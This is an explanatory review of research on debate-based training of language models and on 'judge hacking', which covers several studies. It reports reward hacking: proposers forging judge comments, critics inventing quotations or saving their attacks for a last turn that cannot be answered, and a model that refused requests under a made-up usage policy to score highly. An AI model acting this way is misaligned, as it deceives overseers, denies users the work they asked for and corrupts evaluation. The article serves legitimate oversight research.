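Training uses the judge's verdicts as a reward, making the model more likely to write answers like those the judge approved. An untrained debater misleads the judge only by chance, but training rewards the debater each time this happens, so it happens more often. Researchers use the term "judge hacking" for winning the judge's approval by exploiting its errors instead of by being right.

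*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows how severe judge hacking can be without debate. A small model, Qwen3-4B, answered school-math problems from GSM8K, judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and was rewarded for those it approved. Zhou kept its accuracy low by making it answer in a format that left little room for reasoning. During training, the share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. This inflation did not occur when Zhou rewarded correct answers instead.

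The judge approved about 96% of right answers both before and after training. Its approval of wrong answers rose from 65% to 91%, so the gap between the two rates shrank from 31 points to 6. A model trained on the judge's verdicts learns from that gap, because if the judge approves right and wrong answers equally often, a right answer gets no more reward than a wrong one.

Using more judges did not solve the problem. A panel of three models from different families, all of which had to agree, still approved 55% of the wrong answers. Making the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging cut its approval of wrong answers from 72% to about 1%. This supports having a judge record its own answer first, but the judge in that test could solve about 93% of the problems. Debate is meant to help a judge that can't solve the problem itself.

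### Debaters trained on stories

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) gave the first evidence that training models to win debates can help a judge. They trained Llama 3 8B to defend assigned answers to questions about stories. The judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on human verdicts, saw only the passages the debaters quoted. At each turn in training, the debater wrote two speeches and was trained to prefer the one that left the judge more confident in its side.

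The trained debaters won 82.5% of their debates against the version they started from, and the judge became four percentage points more accurate. Training a consultant did not produce a similar gain. After training, the debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story, while the consultant quoted less and repeated itself more. The debaters' win rates also carried over to a different judge much better than the consultant's did, which suggests that the consultant had learned tricks that worked mainly on the judge it trained against.

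Rebuttals seem to have contributed little to the gain. Judges were right 77% of the time after debates and 75% after reading arguments from two consultants who had never seen each other's. They were also as accurate when each debater had one turn, with no chance to reply, as when each had two. Judges apparently benefited from having the evidence for both sides, and training against an opponent may have discouraged empty claims.

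The experimenters assigned each debater an answer to defend, so training could improve the arguments but not the answers. But a developer who uses debate for training wants a model that gives better answers.

### Google DeepMind's experiment

Brown-Cohen and Kenton, with colleagues at Google DeepMind, tested whether debate produces such a model. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on math problems similar to those in the AIME, a US competition. The model played both proposer and critic. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read the solution and the critique and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The proposer's reward was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's was the rest. If six of the eight votes favored the proposer, it received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

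The judge did not change during training. It could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The other model started slightly below that but soon passed it with training. The researchers compared debate with two other ways of training the same model. In one, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, a program rewarded answers that matched the answer key, which shows roughly how well the model could do with perfect feedback. The table shows the highest accuracy the model reached with each method on problems held out from training.

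| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy (%) | Lower end of 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.63 | 71.74 |
| Judge, after a debate | 74.74 | 73.69 |
| Answer key | 77.30 | 75.85 |

Using the answer key instead of the judge alone raised the peak by 4.67 points. Debate raised it by 2.11 points without using the answer key, and therefore recovered 45% of the difference:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 0.45

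The 45% figure is uncertain, partly because the researchers trained only one model on the answer key. If that model's peak had been one point higher, which is within the margin of error, debate would have recovered 37% of the gap, and if it had been one point lower, 57%. The researchers estimate a 99.87% probability that debate's true peak was higher than the judge's alone, but concede that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. Each peak is also the best of many noisy measurements, and debate had more chances to get a high one by luck because it stayed near its peak for longer.

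### Why a steady judge matters more than two points

A gain of two points would be modest even if it were certain. The difference after the peak matters more. Accuracy fell without a critic, even as the judge's approval kept rising, but with one it leveled off and stayed near its peak for much of the training.

A developer needs correct answers to find the peak and stop training there. On a task without them, the developer would see the reward rising and keep training. A method that reaches 74% and stays there is therefore more useful than one that reaches 74% and then declines.

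The researchers scored the judge's verdicts with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every verdict is right and 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. A judge that approves everything scores low on it, as on macro-F1. The coefficient fell steadily without a critic and held up much longer with one.

The transcripts show that, without a critic, the proposer learned to insert fake comments from the judge or an opponent. These appeared in about 90% of its answers by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by the 60% mark. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In debates, the proposer still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed, but it did not learn to impersonate the judge.

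Judge hacking may also be easier to learn than math. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, the model trained on the answer key did much worse on new problems, while the model trained on the judge's verdicts lost less of its reward on them. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar from one question to the next, whereas mathematical skill is more specific. A few exploitable training problems could therefore teach a model habits that it uses on all problems.

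Accuracy may have held steady under debate partly because training was slower. To keep the two roles stable, the researchers cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to a quarter of its usual value, and used only half of each batch to train the proposer's solutions. A proposer that learns more slowly should also take longer to find the judge's weaknesses. But the proposer seems to have stopped improving about 40% of the way through training, and accuracy held up after that, which counts against this explanation. A run with equally small updates but no critic would show how much of the steadiness came from slower training.

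### Limiting the critic

Debate worked only after the researchers limited the length of the critic's speeches. In early experiments without a limit, critiques grew longer and the critic won almost every debate, because the judge tended to trust longer arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the proposer's accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words prevented this. The critic could still reason at any length, but the judge never saw that reasoning.

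Even with a limit, many critiques were poor. The critic sometimes pointed out a step the proposer had skipped, but it also quibbled over the wording of the problem and used bold type and capital letters to insist that the solution contained a catastrophic flaw. One version of its instructions included confirming correct solutions, and the critic often did so early in training. By the end it rarely conceded, because its reward was higher when the judge rejected the solution.

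Brown-Cohen and Kenton are not very concerned about a critic that lies, as long as the proposer's first answer improves, because they keep only that answer once training ends. They compare the critic to a defense attorney who argues the case regardless of guilt. But the comparison assumes that the judge can tell a strong argument from a merely forceful one, and the need for a 150-word limit suggests that this judge often couldn't. The limit can also hurt an honest critic, since some errors take more than 150 words to explain, and a critic that has to leave out the explanation may lose to a proposer that is wrong.

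Another experiment suggests that the judge limited the gains. The researchers trained only the critic, using the answer key. It learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The judge's verdicts were either too inconsistent for the critic to learn from or too hard to change. This may be one reason debate did not reach the accuracy achieved with the answer key.

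In one test, the rewards also overrode an instruction telling the proposer to give wrong answers. The proposer's accuracy started much lower but recovered to about the usual peak, because correct solutions won more often. The researchers call this a mild test. An instruction in a prompt is much easier to train away than a goal the model has already learned and has an incentive to hide.

### When a rebuttal helps

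The researchers also tried letting the proposer answer the critic before the judge voted, but this rebuttal brought no advantage in early experiments with the normal judge. Similarly, Elasky and colleagues found that removing rebuttals barely changed judges' verdicts in debates between untrained models, although they drew no conclusion about training from this result.

The result was different when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words, so it could hardly solve the problems itself. Its verdicts then stayed most accurate when debates included a rebuttal, less accurate with a critique alone, and least accurate with no critic. The proposer's accuracy followed the same order. A proposer trained with the weakened judge and a rebuttal was almost as accurate as one trained with the normal judge and a critique alone.

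One possible reason is that the normal judge could check the solution step by step to see whether the critic's objection was sound. The weakened judge could not, and critics exploited this by inventing quotations from the solution or claiming that the proposer had misread the question. A proposer allowed to reply can point out that a quotation is invented.

The transcripts support this only in part. The judge paid more attention to the mathematics when there was a rebuttal, but the rebuttals were full of capital letters and accusations against the critic. The rebuttal also gave the proposer the last word, which may have canceled out an unfair advantage for the critic without adding much information. Letting the critic speak again after the rebuttal would help distinguish these explanations. The experiment adds only one turn, so it can't show whether a still weaker judge would benefit from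 several.

### Selecting answers instead of training

Training runs are expensive, so the research group Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N, a cheaper substitute that leaves the model unchanged. The researchers sampled 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, and had a weaker judge score every pair. They then calculated what would happen if the proposer drew n of its solutions at random and kept the one the judge scored highest, while the critic kept the critique that lowered the solution's score most.

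If the solutions are ranked from 1 (worst) to N (best) by the judge's score, the chance of keeping the one with rank r is

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that none of the n draws ranks above r, and the second is the chance that all of them rank below r. With 50 solutions and ten draws, the judge's favorite is kept 18% of the time, and one of the judge's top five is kept 65% of the time. Raising n therefore selects more strongly for whatever the judge rewards, as training would.

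Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both debaters on 28 problems of three kinds. In the main experiments the judge, Qwen3.6-35B, answered only yes or no, and its probability of saying yes was the score.

| Task | Selecting with no critic | Adding a critic | Adding a rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs (LiveCodeBench) | judge approved more, accuracy fell | accuracy rose | accuracy rose further |
| Grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | accuracy rose by about 20 points | accuracy rose further | accuracy rose further |
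| Formal proofs (Lean) | judge hacking | less judge hacking | accuracy fell, judge approved more |

Extra turns reduced judge hacking on some tasks. To check whether the additional text was responsible, the researchers gave a lone proposer as much room to think as the longest debate used. Debate did better on programs and puzzles, but on Lean proofs the extra thinking helped more than debate did.

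Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and the judge had to guess, without running each proof, whether it would pass. That may explain why a rebuttal hurt. A proposer can confidently assert that a lemma exists, or that a command completes the proof, and a judge without the software cannot easily check either claim.

On average, selecting the strongest critiques to win the debate worked only slightly better than using an ordinary critic prompted to attack the solution. In a follow-up analysis, averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped a good deal, while picking the most damaging critique added little in most settings.

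This seems to conflict with the Google DeepMind study, where early runs with a fixed critic did no better than training without one. The difference may come from how much the proposer can change. Best-of-N only picks from solutions the model would have written anyway, so an ordinary critic can still be effective. A proposer that makes thousands of attempts in training could learn a style of argument that defeats a fixed critic on every question. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't detect tricks that carry over from one question to another, which are the tricks that the proposer trained without a critic learned.

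One of its examples also shows how a critic can win with a bad argument. A program used a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a branching network. In a weak critique, the critic tested small cases and found no error, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. In a stronger critique, the critic tested a network with two points attached to a center. The formula gives 6 for this network, but the critic said the right value was 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

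The correct value is 5. The first step reaches one point, the second returns to the center, and reaching the other point takes three more steps on average. So the critic was right that the program was wrong, but the calculation that convinced the judge was wrong too. A judge that had checked the critic's arithmetic would have found the mistake. The same confident style would presumably also work against a correct program.

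### Critics that attack correct answers

In a concurrent experiment that Brown-Cohen and Kenton contrast with their own, Qwen3-30B-A3B played both the proposer and the critic on MATH problems, with a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, as the judge. The proposer became more accurate over training, and its final accuracy fell between that of a model trained without a critic and that of a model trained on correct answers. But the judge also rejected more and more correct solutions, because the critic had learned to condemn every solution harshly.

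In four-turn debates, the critic learned to agree at first that the solution seemed correct, then attack it in the final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. With a stronger judge, the critic learned this more slowly but still learned it. The results come from one run of each setup, so the size of the accuracy gain is uncertain, but the transcripts clearly show the change in the critic's behavior.

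A proposer can improve while its judge gets worse. The invented figures below illustrate how, with 70% of the proposer's answers assumed to be right.

| State of the judge | Right answers approved (%) | Wrong answers approved (%) | Verdicts that are correct (%) | Matthews coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90 | 50 | 78 | 0.44 |
| Hacked by the proposer | 98 | 93 | 71 | 0.12 |
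| Hacked by the critic | 30 | 5 | 50 | 0.27 |

The judge hacked by the critic is the least accurate of the three, but it is still much more likely to approve a right answer than a wrong one, so the proposer still gains by being right. When the proposer has hacked the judge, more verdicts are correct, but right and wrong answers earn almost the same reward. When the goal is to improve answers, a judge that is too harsh can therefore do less damage than one that is too lenient.

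This has a limit. If the critic gets nearly every answer rejected, right answers no longer earn more reward than wrong ones, and the proposer has nothing to learn from. That would explain why accuracy collapsed in the Google DeepMind runs without a word limit. It also means that a judge the critic has learned to exploit is of little use to anyone who needs its verdicts, for example to decide which of a model's answers to trust.

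Although the two studies' headline results differ, critics hacked the judge in both when nothing restrained them. Brown-Cohen and Kenton attribute much of the difference to the choice of problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems, and the other team had to limit the length of its reasoning to hold it back. If 90% of solutions are right, a critic that objects only to real errors can win at most 10% of debates, so most of a critic's possible reward comes from getting correct solutions rejected. If 70% are right, honest objections can win up to 30%, so harder problems give a critic more reason to look for real mistakes.

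The judges differed too. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite could reason through competition problems, while Llama 3.1 8B was less able to check what the critic told it. When the Google DeepMind team weakened its own judge, critics began to bluff in much the same way. Having the last word can't be the whole explanation, because the critic also spoke last in the team's successful debates. No experiment has varied the word limit, the difficulty of the problems and the judge separately, so it isn't clear which matters most. Guan and Hou, who trained a prover and an estimator, made no lasting progress, but their models were far smaller.

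### Wider gaps between debaters and judge

In the Google DeepMind study, the judge could solve 67% of the problems and the best debate-trained proposer about 75%. Overseeing much more capable systems would involve a far larger gap. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how well debate would work as the gap widens, using models that were instructed to debate or judge but not trained to do so.

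They measured ability with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games in eleven. For general ability, they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' replies. They also gave each model separate ratings as a judge and as a debater on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

More capable models were better judges, but as debaters they were no better at misleading a judge. Engels and colleagues consider this promising because a developer could improve oversight by improving the judge without the debaters catching up. The result for debaters is less surprising than it sounds, because the same model argued both sides and any extra skill helped the honest side as much as the dishonest one.

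Their estimate for a large gap is much less encouraging. When the system under supervision is 400 points ahead, they expect debate to succeed 51.7% of the time, compared with 50% for a judge that picks a side at random. That estimate holds even if developers can use a chain of intermediate models, each supervising the next. The three other oversight games they studied had success rates between 9.4% and 13.5%, but a random player almost never wins those, so debate's higher figure doesn't show that it is the best method.

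The 51.7% figure comes from lines fitted to the ratings on one set of questions, and training could raise or lower it. Debaters might learn to explain points that a weak judge would otherwise miss, as the rebuttals may have done for the weakened Gemini judge. They might also learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses, which untrained models would find only by accident.

### Tasks without an answer key

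All the training described here used tasks with verifiable answers. The researchers mostly kept those answers out of the training and used them to check whether the models had learned to exploit the judge. This check isn't possible on tasks such as open-ended research.

Debate may work unusually well in math because a judge can redo a disputed calculation. On other tasks, persuasive but flawed arguments could be much harder to tell from valid ones, as Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge. Zhou got good results by requiring the judge to commit to its own answer first, but that would also be difficult when a question has countless acceptable answers and there is nothing to check them against.

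Math was harder than other tasks in one respect, because the judge had to rule only on the final answer, and a solution with a faulty step can still end in the right number. Finding a flaw therefore didn't settle whether the answer was right, and the judge might have had to solve the problem itself. A critic's objection could be easier to use on a task where a flaw counts directly against the work.

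Choosing the rules of the debate would also be harder for tasks without an answer key. A developer would still notice a critic that wins nearly every debate, but a proposer that slowly learns to mislead the judge is much harder to notice because its rising reward looks like progress. For these tasks, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training smaller models and using a more powerful judge, kept out of the training, in place of known correct answers.

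Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained Llama 3.1 8B without debate to satisfy a small judge on general requests, and measured its progress with a much larger judge, gpt-oss-120b. Training failed badly when the small judge scored answers without reasoning first. Its scores rose while the large judge's eventually fell, which showed that the model had learned to exploit the small judge. When the small judge reasoned before scoring, both judges' scores rose.

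The model fooled them both by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and adding an assessment that declared the refusal appropriate. These replies scored 89.6% on a public creative writing test judged by GPT-4.1, above Gemini 2.5's 85.2%. A person could see at once that they contained no creative writing.

A critic with the same access to the replies might have pointed that out, and the judge could have confirmed it by rereading the request. Nobody has tested whether a critic would do this or would instead learn to make good stories look like violations. The test would need people to read a sample of the answers throughout training, because a stronger model may approve answers despite the problem.
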